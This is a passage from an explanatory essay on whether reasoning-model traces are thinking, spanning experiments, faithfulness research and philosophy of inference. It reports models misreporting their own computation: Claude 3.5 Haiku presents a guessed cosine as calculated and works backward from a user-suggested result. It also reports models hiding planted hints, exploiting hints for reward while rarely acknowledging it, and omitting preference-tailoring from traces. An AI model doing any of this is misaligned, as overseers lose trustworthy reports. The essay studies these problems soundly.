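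Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested content more directly. They gave six models short, correct solutions and padded some of the solutions with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 percentage points. Accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with solutions of roughly the same length that spelled out the reasoning than with the padded ones. In a separate comparison of traces that models wrote themselves, longer traces that succeeded where shorter ones failed tended to contain more checks, but not more restatement. The padding experiment is especially relevant to premise 2 because it varies what a trained model reads rather than its training data.

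### Traces as learned prompt additions

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop expecting traces to mean anything to the end user. They write that any such meaning "might be a fortuitous coincidence" of the human reasoning in the training data. They want people to base trust on independent checks of the solution, and they would let developers train traces purely for accuracy, even if the traces no longer look like language.

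Their alternative is that the trace is a *prompt augmentation*. Finding a good addition for each task is then something a model can learn:

$$PA = f_\theta(T, \text{LLM})$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that takes the task $T$ and the model and produces the added text $PA$. A reasoning model has this function built in, and outcome reward adjusts it. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the text may work by making unfamiliar problems look more like those in the training data. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares it to mumbling words to jog one's memory, where related words may help but it hardly matters which ones.

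The formula is compatible with premise 2. For the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the remainders 147 and 21 are excellent additions to the prompt because of what they mean. The hypothesis competes with premise 2 only if additions work in some other way, for instance as learned cues. Paraphrasing a step should then weaken its effect, whereas it should make little difference if the step works through its meaning. Wang and Reid rewrote solutions in short and long versions with the same operations, and hid the numbers so that the models couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy typically differed by 1 to 4 points, although one model did 28 points better with the long version on a letter-joining task. These results favor the view that the meaning of the steps matters, but not decisively.

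Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that describing a solution step by step before giving it would be much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. That may be true for short problems, but the complexity results suggest that writing out the steps is easier for long serial ones, because a single pass has too few layers to reach the answer and each written step is a small task.

The position paper claims less than its title suggests. It explicitly exempts research on how traces help the model, including Bogdan and colleagues' work on thought anchors. It argues that traces don't need a readable meaning, not that they can never have one. Some of its evidence is also compatible with meaningful steps. For example, it cites Dualformer, a model that learned from A* logs with steps missing, as a success with "wrong traces", but the steps that remain in such a log can still be true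 statements about the maze.

### Imitation of training patterns

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), also from Arizona State University, argues that a model's steps imitate patterns from its training data and fail when a problem departs from those patterns. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, then varied the task, the length and the format.

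Goedecke's *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* gives a simplified example of the paper's set-up. An operation might move every letter forward by one, turning ABCD into BCDE, and the trace shows the letters after each operation. The model had trouble when familiar operations came in an unfamiliar combination, the chain was slightly longer than in training, or the input contained a meaningless extra token. A little further training fixed each problem, but only for the specific pattern it covered. The paper calls such reasoning "a brittle mirage".

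Goedecke objects that the model had only about 600,000 parameters and didn't use natural language. The task also involved following instructions, and the model couldn't choose between approaches or write "wait" and try something else. Goedecke adds that the paper never compares the model with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their field.

The objection about model size is strong, since the effects of filler alone differed greatly between small and large models. The objection about choice is less convincing. Finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by repeated division involves no choice either, and most people would call it reasoning. The objection also doesn't apply to the maze experiments, in which A* explores one route and then turns to another.

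For premise 2, though, it matters more that a model can imitate familiar steps and still use their meaning. If it copies a step into the wrong place and then gets the wrong answer, it may have failed *because* it used the content of that step. The word problems with manatees are a good example of habit. In training, every question asked for the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers asked about an earlier one, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems with 20 operations, and most of the extra steps belonged to the chain for the original question. The model was partly following a routine, but over 96% of its correct answers still included only the necessary steps.

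### The version of premise 2 that survives

Nobody has published a swapped-trace experiment on a leading commercial model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who holds that the company's model reasons as a human would, points to the chain of thought for the unit distance proof as evidence that anyone can inspect. That text is a rewritten summary, so it can show that the argument makes sense, but not that the model's original tokens meant the same thing or that the proof depended on their meaning. Bubeck also attributes some earlier critical results from Apple researchers to a training quirk that newer models don't have. That reply doesn't address the existing swapped-trace experiments, which didn't test OpenAI's models.

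William Merrill, who worked on both the dots and the complexity proofs, told Quanta Magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." He is right that this isn't guaranteed for every trace. Premise 2 is false if it means that every helpful token helps through its content, or that a trace must be valid to be useful.

For long serial problems, however, the result about dots supports a weaker version. Written steps can take a transformer beyond TC⁰, but dots can't. The only difference is that the model chooses the written tokens, while the dots are always the same. So when a problem needs written steps, the model's choice of tokens must carry information that later passes use. A swapped log can't carry that information because it is unrelated to the problem, which is consistent with the swapped model's collapse on long word problems.

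The mathematics would allow that information to be in a private code. Experiments suggest that it is usually in the steps' ordinary meaning, though this evidence is less complete than the mathematics. Irrelevant padding doesn't replace reasoning of the same length, paraphrases mostly preserve the reasoning's effect, and changing the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces often changed the answer. All of this evidence comes from models that first learned language from human text. More training for correct answers alone could weaken the connection between the steps' ordinary meaning and the information they carry. Premise 2 is therefore best read as a claim about some steps, on problems that need them, in models like today's.

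## Thinking compared with a report of thinking

Reasoning text can store results that the model uses in later passes, and it can also describe the model's computation to a reader. Faithfulness is only about how accurately the text describes that computation. Much of the evidence against calling traces "thinking" shows that they are poor descriptions, but the three-premise argument depends only on their storing results that the model uses later.

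### Carrying without describing, and describing without carrying

Suppose a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 writes only "147, 21" and then answers 21. Later forward passes can use each number, so the text carries the computation forward, but it hardly describes that computation. A reader couldn't tell whether the model divided, subtracted 462 twice, or remembered the numbers from its training data.

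Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation came after the answer, so it played no part in the calculation, and it described the calculation incorrectly. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding in a single pass.

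The model gave its explanation after answering, so the example is weaker evidence about reasoning traces than it may seem. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, later passes could have used those steps, and the description might have been true.

Anthropic also examined steps that the model wrote before its answer. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations represented the square root of 64, as its text implied, so the written steps were part of the computation and also described it. The cosine of a large number was too hard for the model, and it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no sign of. In one case, it had to multiply such a cosine by 5, and the user had suggested that the result was 4. The model worked backward from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. The next step could still use that number, but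 the model had presented it as a cosine it had calculated. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, so the researchers may have missed a calculation.

### Planted hints

Most of the evidence on the faithfulness of traces comes from experiments with planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace acknowledges the hint.

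*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which predates reasoning models. Turpin's group added biases to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and the models followed them without mentioning them in their written reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

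Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using the same six kinds of hint but wording them more explicitly. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge hints. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen's group. Young attributes the difference to the plainer hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

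The definition matters a great deal. Young also used a second method, which searched each trace for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgment:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
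| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint ranks second lowest under the judge and highest under the word search, probably because the word search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the same answer on other grounds.

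Traces still reveal much more than answers do. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment, but answers are also shorter and leave out most of what is in the trace.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested newer models in a more realistic setting. Instead of a hint, they gave the models information about the user's preferences, such as political views. One scenario involved a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information came in the user's message or through a tool, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or a browsing history. They checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor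 the answer to the preference, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference.

All 15 models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this difference. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information. Some of these answers may still have matched the preference by coincidence, in which case the model had no decision to record.

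### Whether a missing hint makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can leave out part of a computation without misdescribing it. A trace will always be incomplete because it has to compress a computation spread across the whole network into a line of text. They tested this mainly on three small Llama and Gemma models, and repeated parts of the work on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B.

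One test replaced each trace that didn't mention the hint with three dots. This changed up to 60% of the small models' answers, depending on the model and the hint, which means many of those traces had contributed to the answer.

They also generated 128 traces for each question. If $n$ of these led to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mentioned the hint, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one mention is:

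$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With the professor hint, this score reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight limits on length. But they gave the model more attempts rather than longer ones. A model that mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its traces would also score almost 0.9 with 16 attempts. A user normally sees only one attempt. They reply that random mentions would make the score grow similarly for every kind of hint, whereas it stayed almost flat for hints in metadata. This reply is weak because the score would also stay flat for a hint that the model almost never mentions.

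Their best evidence separates two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the trace the model writes without the hint, $c_h$ the trace it writes with the hint but without mentioning it, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions:

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

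They measured the indirect effect by giving the model the question without the hint, and the trace that the hint had produced. With the professor hint, the trace alone changed the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three question sets. The hint therefore worked partly by changing what the model wrote.

Like the test with dots, this shows that traces carry a hint's influence, but neither test compares a trace with the process it describes. Suppose a model argues for option B because a professor favored B, and then chooses B because of its own argument. Both tests would count the trace as faithful, though it would mislead a reader who wanted to know why the model had argued for B. Another of their tests, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness, made a model unlearn one written step at a time and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without a trace.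 For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned, and the rates for Gemma were lower.

The judge that looked for mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava got the same results from the dots and unlearning tests when they kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words. They are right that an omission doesn't make the written steps false. But most of their evidence supports premise 1, that the answer depends on the trace, not the claim that traces are faithful.

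### Tokens as stored state

Levy and colleagues explain how a trace can be useful and still misdescribe the computation. They turn their whiteboard room, with its memory resets, into a formula, in which $S_0$ is the user's input and $\mathcal{M}$ is one forward pass, including the choice of a token:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

The symbol ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. The next pass depends only on $S_{k+1}$. In computer science, a process's *state* is the information it needs to continue, so Levy and colleagues call their view "State over Tokens".

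A log records what happened, while a state needs to contain only what the next step requires, and different computations can lead to the same state. In a shorter version of the paper, someone writes "CHECK" on the board to mark the place to resume, but an onlooker takes it to mean "check the previous step". Similarly, a model's "I need to reconsider this approach" might be a marker rather than a real change of mind.

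The formula may also explain why models leave out hints. A hint is part of $S_0$, so every later pass can read it whether or not the model copies it into the trace. Later passes can read the number 147 only after the model writes it down. A trace could therefore omit the professor's opinion every time and still work well as state.

Levy and colleagues overgeneralize when they state that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. The evidence they cite shows omissions and mismatches in particular cases, but the trace for the square root of 0.64 matched what the researchers found in the network. Their framework shows only that useful text doesn't have to describe the computation. Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they also suggest that training on human language may favor readable traces.

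One sequence of tokens may not be able to serve as both an efficient state and a full explanation. The most useful state might be repetitive or cryptic, while clear English might leave out something the next step needs. The model would also have to describe its own computation while carrying it out, which outcome reward doesn't directly train it to do.

### Why an unfaithful trace can still be part of thinking

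People also misreport how they think. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes didn't notice what had influenced them, or noticed it but didn't realize it had affected their response. In the paper's best-known example, shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings were influenced by the position of each pair, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes a later experiment in which people chose between two jams, then had to explain their choice while tasting it again. Sometimes the experimenters secretly gave them the jam they had rejected. More than half the time, people didn't notice the swap and justified a choice they hadn't made.

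The accuracy of a report doesn't show whether the process it describes was thinking. When people report their thinking inaccurately, nobody concludes that they weren't thinking, and a simple program can keep a perfect log of its steps without thinking.

Later work judges people's reports of their reasons more favorably. *Stranger than Fiction* points out that the position of a pair of stockings might have made it look brighter. A shopper who cited its brightness would then have given the real reason for the choice, even though the pair was no brighter than the others. Similarly, a hint could make an option look better supported to a model, which would then cite the support and not the hint. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people described their own decision processes more accurately than observers did, although the observers also did fairly well.

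Nisbett and Wilson's doubts were also narrower than many readers assume. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that they accepted that people know what they are paying attention to and what they are feeling. They doubted people's reports of why they respond as they do. The same distinction applies to traces. Hint experiments test whether a model reports why it chose an answer, but premise 2 depends on whether the model uses the 147 it has written as the number 147, which those experiments don't test.

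The comparison with people is limited, however, because there is plenty of evidence that people think apart from what they say about it. With models, readers often treat the trace as the evidence because it sounds like someone thinking. Unfaithful traces are a good reason not to do that. Evidence that a model thinks has to come from how the steps affect the answer, as in experiments that change a step and check whether the answer changes.

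Some unfaithful traces do count against the claim that reasoning tokens are thinking. Premise 3 requires each step to respond to the one before it. A model that overlooks a hint's influence can still meet that condition, but a model that guesses a cosine and presents the guess as a calculated result does not, at least for that step.

### What readers take from a trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how traces affect people's trust in answers. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which most of them couldn't confidently solve. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers:

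| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In these figures, traces made people more likely to accept correct answers but made almost no difference to whether they accepted wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so chance could explain the increase. The figures therefore don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people more likely to accept answers whether they are right or wrong, or the claim in Kambhampati's position paper that traces lead people to accept wrong answers.

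People's ratings of the texts are better evidence of harm. After each question, they said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published rates imply that people accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and about 22% when they didn't. This doesn't prove that the trace persuaded them, since people who already believe an answer may be more likely to find its trace helpful.

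People rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after R1 had answered, so they played no part in producing the answers. The participants mistook persuasive arguments for explanations of how R1 reached its answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed.

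A trace can still justify trust in an answer if the reader checks it. Levy and colleagues point out that valid steps support the answer even if the model found it another way. Anyone can check the divisions that lead from 1071 and 462 to 21, but most participants in the exam study didn't know enough to check the steps they were shown.

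## Philosophical accounts of reasoning, inner speech and external notes

According to premise 3 of the three-premise argument, a process is thinking if it gets from a question to an answer through steps that have content and each respond to the last. Most of the relevant philosophy is about *inference*, the kind of thinking in which someone reaches a conclusion from other thoughts. Some thinking, such as daydreaming, isn't inference, so a process could fail every account of inference and still be thinking of a looser kind. But people who say that reasoning models think don't mean this looser kind.

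In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) order the main accounts of reasoning from most to least demanding. Whether a language model can reason depends partly on which account is right and partly on what happens inside the model.

### Taking premises to support a conclusion

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, introduces a kind of reasoning that is quick and fairly automatic but still conscious and voluntary. In his example, you wake up and remember that it rained last night. You know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so you conclude that they are wet and choose your shoes accordingly.

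Boghossian's main requirement for inference is the *taking condition*. The thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. This excludes cases in which one belief merely triggers another. Someone who thinks of wet streets after thinking of rain, only because they associate the two, hasn't inferred anything.

In the trace about 1071 and 462, a model might write "462 = 3 × 147 + 21, so the remainder is 21." The word "so" does not establish that the model takes the equation to support the conclusion, because a model can learn from human text where "so" usually goes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku presented a guessed cosine as though it had calculated it. To meet the taking condition, the model would have to believe the equation, recognize that it supports the conclusion, and draw the conclusion for that reason. For the kind of inference Boghossian has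 in mind, it would also have to do this consciously.

It is controversial whether language models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training, so they had probably learned to detect something other than truth. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, by contrast, argue that people reliably and literally describe models as answering questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Their argument starts from how people talk about models, and McDermott's warning about wishful names should make us cautious about that kind of evidence.

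On Boghossian's account, models can't infer anything if they have no beliefs, however good their traces are. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) distinguishes an argument, which can be written on a page, from an inference, which someone has to make. So a model that produces a trace anyone can check hasn't necessarily inferred anything.

The taking condition has a well-known difficulty. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, the thinker has to get from the premises and this belief to the conclusion. That looks like another inference, which requires another taking, and so on without end. Boghossian doesn't think appealing to processes below the level of the person solves the problem. Wright (2012) agrees that it can't as long as the taking condition stands, and concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference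 Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects the condition, arguing that it can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, notes that much of the debate among those three philosophers is about this condition.

Boghossian's own response is to treat rule-following as basic and unanalyzable, which makes his account very hard to apply to a machine. If nothing simpler explains what it is to follow a rule, neither measuring a model's activations nor changing a step in an experiment could show that the model follows one. Brain scans couldn't show it in people either. Because other people resemble us, we assume that they follow rules, but it's unclear how much resemblance is enough.

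### Inference without awareness

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, draw on psychology to ask how inference differs from association. In one experiment they discuss, people read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then p appeared for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that people weren't aware of it. This made q easier to process, but showing q in the same way did not make p easier to process. A mere association between p and q should have worked in both directions, so people seem to have drawn the valid inference without noticing.

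Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic unit of such reasoning a *bare inferential transition*. A step from one mental state to another is a bare inferential transition if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states have parts that combine in a definite structure, as the words of a sentence do and the regions of a photograph don't.
2. The system has a built-in logical rule, and the states fit the two halves of that rule because of their structure.
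3. Nothing else is responsible for the step.

A rule is built into a system if the system would follow it whenever it applies, unless something interferes. The system doesn't have to represent the rule, which avoids the regress. The rule also has to be logical. A device that always moved from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would follow a rule, but the rule would be about rain and streets rather than the form of an argument.

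Inferences respond to evidence in a way that associations don't. If you found out that every yellow banana you had seen was part of a prank, and that bananas are really red, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But an association between two thoughts can survive the discovery that they are unrelated. Breaking it requires repeatedly having each thought without the other.

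The text of a reasoning trace easily meets the requirement about structure. The requirement about rules is harder to assess. The definition is about what the system would do, so training could produce a transformer that meets this requirement even though nobody programs logical rules into it. The definition also allows for errors. A person who knows English but can't speak after a stroke hasn't lost the rules of English, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat a slip in reasoning similarly if its cause is another system or something at a lower level, such as a limit on memory. The weighted random draw that picks each token could count as such a cause, so a model that almost always reaches the valid conclusion but occasionally picks an unlikely token might still have the rule.

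Their account is stricter about steps that depend on what the words mean. Moving from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is an inference only if the thinker uses the knowledge that red things are coloured. Otherwise it is an association that happens to be sound. The same applies when the model in the trace about 1071 and 462 finds the remainder 147, drops 1071 and continues with 462 and 147. This works because replacing the larger number with the remainder never changes the greatest common divisor. If the model makes the move only because it appeared in worked examples in its training data, the move isn't an inference on this account, even though it is correct and the next step depends on it. A typical trace leaves out the fact that justifies the move, so readers can't tell from the trace alone whether the model used it.

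Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a built-in rule is enough for an implicit form of taking. For explicit taking, the thinker must also be disposed to endorse the step. A model will usually endorse its own steps when asked, but Claude 3.5 Haiku also endorsed a method of addition it hadn't used. If endorsing a step only means saying yes to it, models meet this condition too easily for us to learn much from it.

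### General procedures and learned patterns

The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a broader distinction, which Millière and Buckner summarize. A *content-specific* computation depends on what it is about. A model that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" has learned something about those words that it can't apply to others. A *non-content-specific* computation follows the same procedure whatever its inputs are about, just like long division works the same way for any two numbers.

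The best evidence that a transformer can learn a general procedure comes from a small model trained on a formal task. In a 2025 study, Yiwei Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to follow chains of assignments in short programs, such as x = 7, y = x, z = y. Early in training, the model relied on shortcuts. Later it developed a mechanism that passed information along the chain regardless of the specific variables and values. The researchers intervened on the network and confirmed that the model used this mechanism.

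The evidence on models trained on ordinary text is less clear. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which language models formed a general circuit for syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the network could override it when a valid argument had a false conclusion. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, that could be interference from another system, and the model could still have the rule. People have a similar bias and accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, but this isn't usually taken to show that they can't reason.

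Researchers also slightly change familiar problems to test whether a model uses a general procedure. A model that has learned the riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers may give the stock answer to a version in which the weights differ. Such failures show that the model matched a pattern on that question, but they provide little evidence about its ability on other questions. The published examples also soon become outdated as models improve.

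A general procedure in a reasoning trace can also consist of content-specific steps. A schoolchild doing long division relies on memorized multiplication facts, such as 7 × 8 = 56. Each fact is about two particular numbers, but the procedure that combines them works for any numbers. A model could likewise recall a learned pattern in each forward pass and still carry out a general procedure over the whole trace. A general procedure may therefore be easier to detect in the sequence of written steps than in any single pass. One sign of it would be that the model continues correctly with numbers that are unlikely to be in its training data.

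But the ten-line Catalan program also follows a general procedure, and Millière and Buckner call such computation the hallmark of classical programs. So Shea's distinction between inference and association doesn't by itself separate thinkers from calculators.

Cameron Buckner's account from 2019 is the most permissive of the four. Buckner wanted to include animals without language, so the account doesn't require sentence-like representations or logical rules. An animal can infer by judging how similar a new situation is to familiar ones, using rich representations, such as mental maps, and rules of thumb that work well in its environment. According to Millière and Buckner, a language model would infer in this sense if general procedures sensitive to structure guided the changes in its activations and it didn't just retrieve memorized answers. Large models probably meet this standard on many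 problems, given how well they solve new ones. But they may also meet it in a single forward pass, before they have written anything, which makes it harder to argue that the trace has much to do with their reasoning.

Millière and Buckner are cautious about traces for a related reason. When a person works out a proof on paper, each written step is a key part of the input to the next one. They cite work from Kambhampati's group as evidence that the steps in a reasoning model's trace don't always play this role. The steps do seem to play it on long serial problems.

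An argument by Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang would rule out in advance that a language model thinks about most subjects. They argue that its evidence is only about words, such as how often "banana" follows "yellow", and that drawing conclusions about bananas from such evidence would be too irrational to count as thinking about bananas. Millière and Buckner reply that training may give a model representations of things outside language, in which case its premises wouldn't be only about words. The argument also looks weaker for arithmetic, since a person calculating with written numerals uses little more than the numerals and the rules for using them.

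### Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, avoid the question of what happens inside the model. They begin with what reasoning models visibly do, which resembles a person thinking through a problem. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity.
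2. This ability can be purely behavioral, so a reasoner doesn't have to understand the principles behind each step.
3. By imitating how people work through problems step by step, reasoning models solve problems, produce new information and correct their own mistakes.
4. So this imitation is a form of reasoning.

Kempt and Lavie support the second premise with examples from human life. Children learn to reason largely by copying others, and adults use shortcuts whose justification they have never understood. People with a practical skill often can't explain how they do it. Kempt and Lavie also compare simulated reasoning to Daniel Kahneman's "fast thinking", which relies on experience and intuition.

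They concede that simulated reasoning is only part of what people do when they reason. They also concede that it is brittle, because models lack common sense and experience of the world, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They accept that it differs fundamentally from human reasoning, and they don't think that passing tests of understanding other minds shows that a model understands them. They consider whether a trace might put into words a reasoning process already going on inside the network, and find little reason to believe that it does.

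The examples of children and shortcuts make the second premise plausible for people. But a child who copies a subtraction method already has beliefs and can often tell when a result is absurd. The examples show that someone can take a step without understanding it, but not that a system that understands nothing could reason.

The first premise doesn't settle whether models reason, because people who doubt that they do also doubt that they have an intellectual capacity of their own. If having such a capacity means only producing the result without outside help, the premise also covers a model that solves the problem in a single pass, and the imitation in the third premise is unnecessary.

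The third premise assumes that the imitated steps produce the answer. Kempt and Lavie write that training rewards logically sound paths to the answer as well as correct answers. That doesn't fit DeepSeek's account of R1, whose rewards never checked whether a step was correct. Models trained on swapped maze logs also found the right path while only imitating the look of a search. The argument therefore depends on the evidence from earlier premises that later steps use the content of earlier ones.

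A more basic objection is that simulating something isn't the same as doing it. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that nobody gets wet in a simulated storm. The usual reply is that some simulations do what they simulate. If a phone simulates an old pocket calculator and you enter 36 + 59, the phone adds the numbers. A storm consists of water and wind, which the simulation lacks, but adding consists of getting from inputs to the right output by suitable steps, which the phone does. So the objection works if reasoning depends on consciousness or on what the reasoner is made of, but fails if reasoning consists of the right relations between steps.

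Even then, it matters what is being simulated. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner argues that early language models such as GPT-3 mimicked what people say when they use a mental faculty, which isn't the same as having the faculty. If you insult a chatbot, it can respond angrily, but if you delete the insult from its input, nothing of the anger remains. Similarly, an actor who copies a long division from a script onto a blackboard writes the right symbols without dividing. If someone changed 147 to 150 in the script, the actor would copy the 150 and then write 21 as before, while someone who was calculating would get 6. A model that gets 6 is simulating the calculation itself and not just how one looks, so the reply about the calculator applies.

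Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, draw a similar distinction for models' reports about themselves. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do, so they attribute the report to mimicry. But they count it as a minimal form of introspection when a model correctly infers its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is, because a causal link connects the report with what it describes. In one example, an older Gemini model judged that its temperature was low because its recent responses had been consistent and focused. The temperature had shaped those responses, and the model inferred it from them. The same question at a high temperature got a wrong answer. They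 add that being able to simulate introspection doesn't rule out having it. The same is true of reasoning, so models' having learned to write traces by imitating people isn't evidence that the traces aren't actual reasoning.

### Inner speech and thinking out loud

People often compare a reasoning trace to the voice in one's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) sets out three views of how that voice relates to thought. The voice may express thoughts that occur in some other form, help people think, or sometimes be thought itself. A philosopher can hold more than one of them.

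Ray Jackendoff is close to the first view. In Jackendoff's account, thought itself is never conscious, and people are aware of thinking only because they hear the sounds that go with it. If reasoning traces were like that, changing their words would not change the answer. That describes R1's deliberation over easy recall questions fairly well, but not its behavior on problems where it needs the written steps.

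Wade Munroe's example of mental arithmetic fits those problems better. Someone adding large numbers may have to carry a six, and silently repeats "six" until it is needed. According to a standard theory of working memory, this repetition preserves only the sound of the word, so the person has to interpret the sound as the number six again before using it. Munroe concludes that the inner speech is essential to the reasoning, though this alone doesn't make it part of the reasoning. Similarly, a transformer that has written "147" has to interpret the token again in the next pass.

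Keith Frankish goes further and counts some inner speech as part of thinking. When deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues, for example, you might ask yourself, "What will it be like?" Memories of earlier parties come up automatically, and you say to yourself that Henry will probably be there. Another automatic process then weighs up an evening with Henry, and you decide to stay at home. Each sentence isolates a smaller problem that a process outside your awareness can handle. In a reasoning model, the tokens would correspond to the sentences and the forward passes to the automatic processes, although a model needs many passes to write one sentence. If Frankish is right about people, the comparison supports counting the words of a trace as part of thinking, provided that the passes between them function as the automatic processes do in people.

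Some experiments suggest that inner speech matters in people. In studies that Buckner reviews, adults who had to repeat sentences while finding their bearings in a room were worse at combining the room's shape with other information. But people differ greatly in how much inner speech they have, and some report almost none. Those with less did worse on rhymes and verbal memory but were not significantly worse at switching between tasks. People can evidently reason in several ways, with or without words, while an ordinary transformer has fewer ways to work through a long serial problem.

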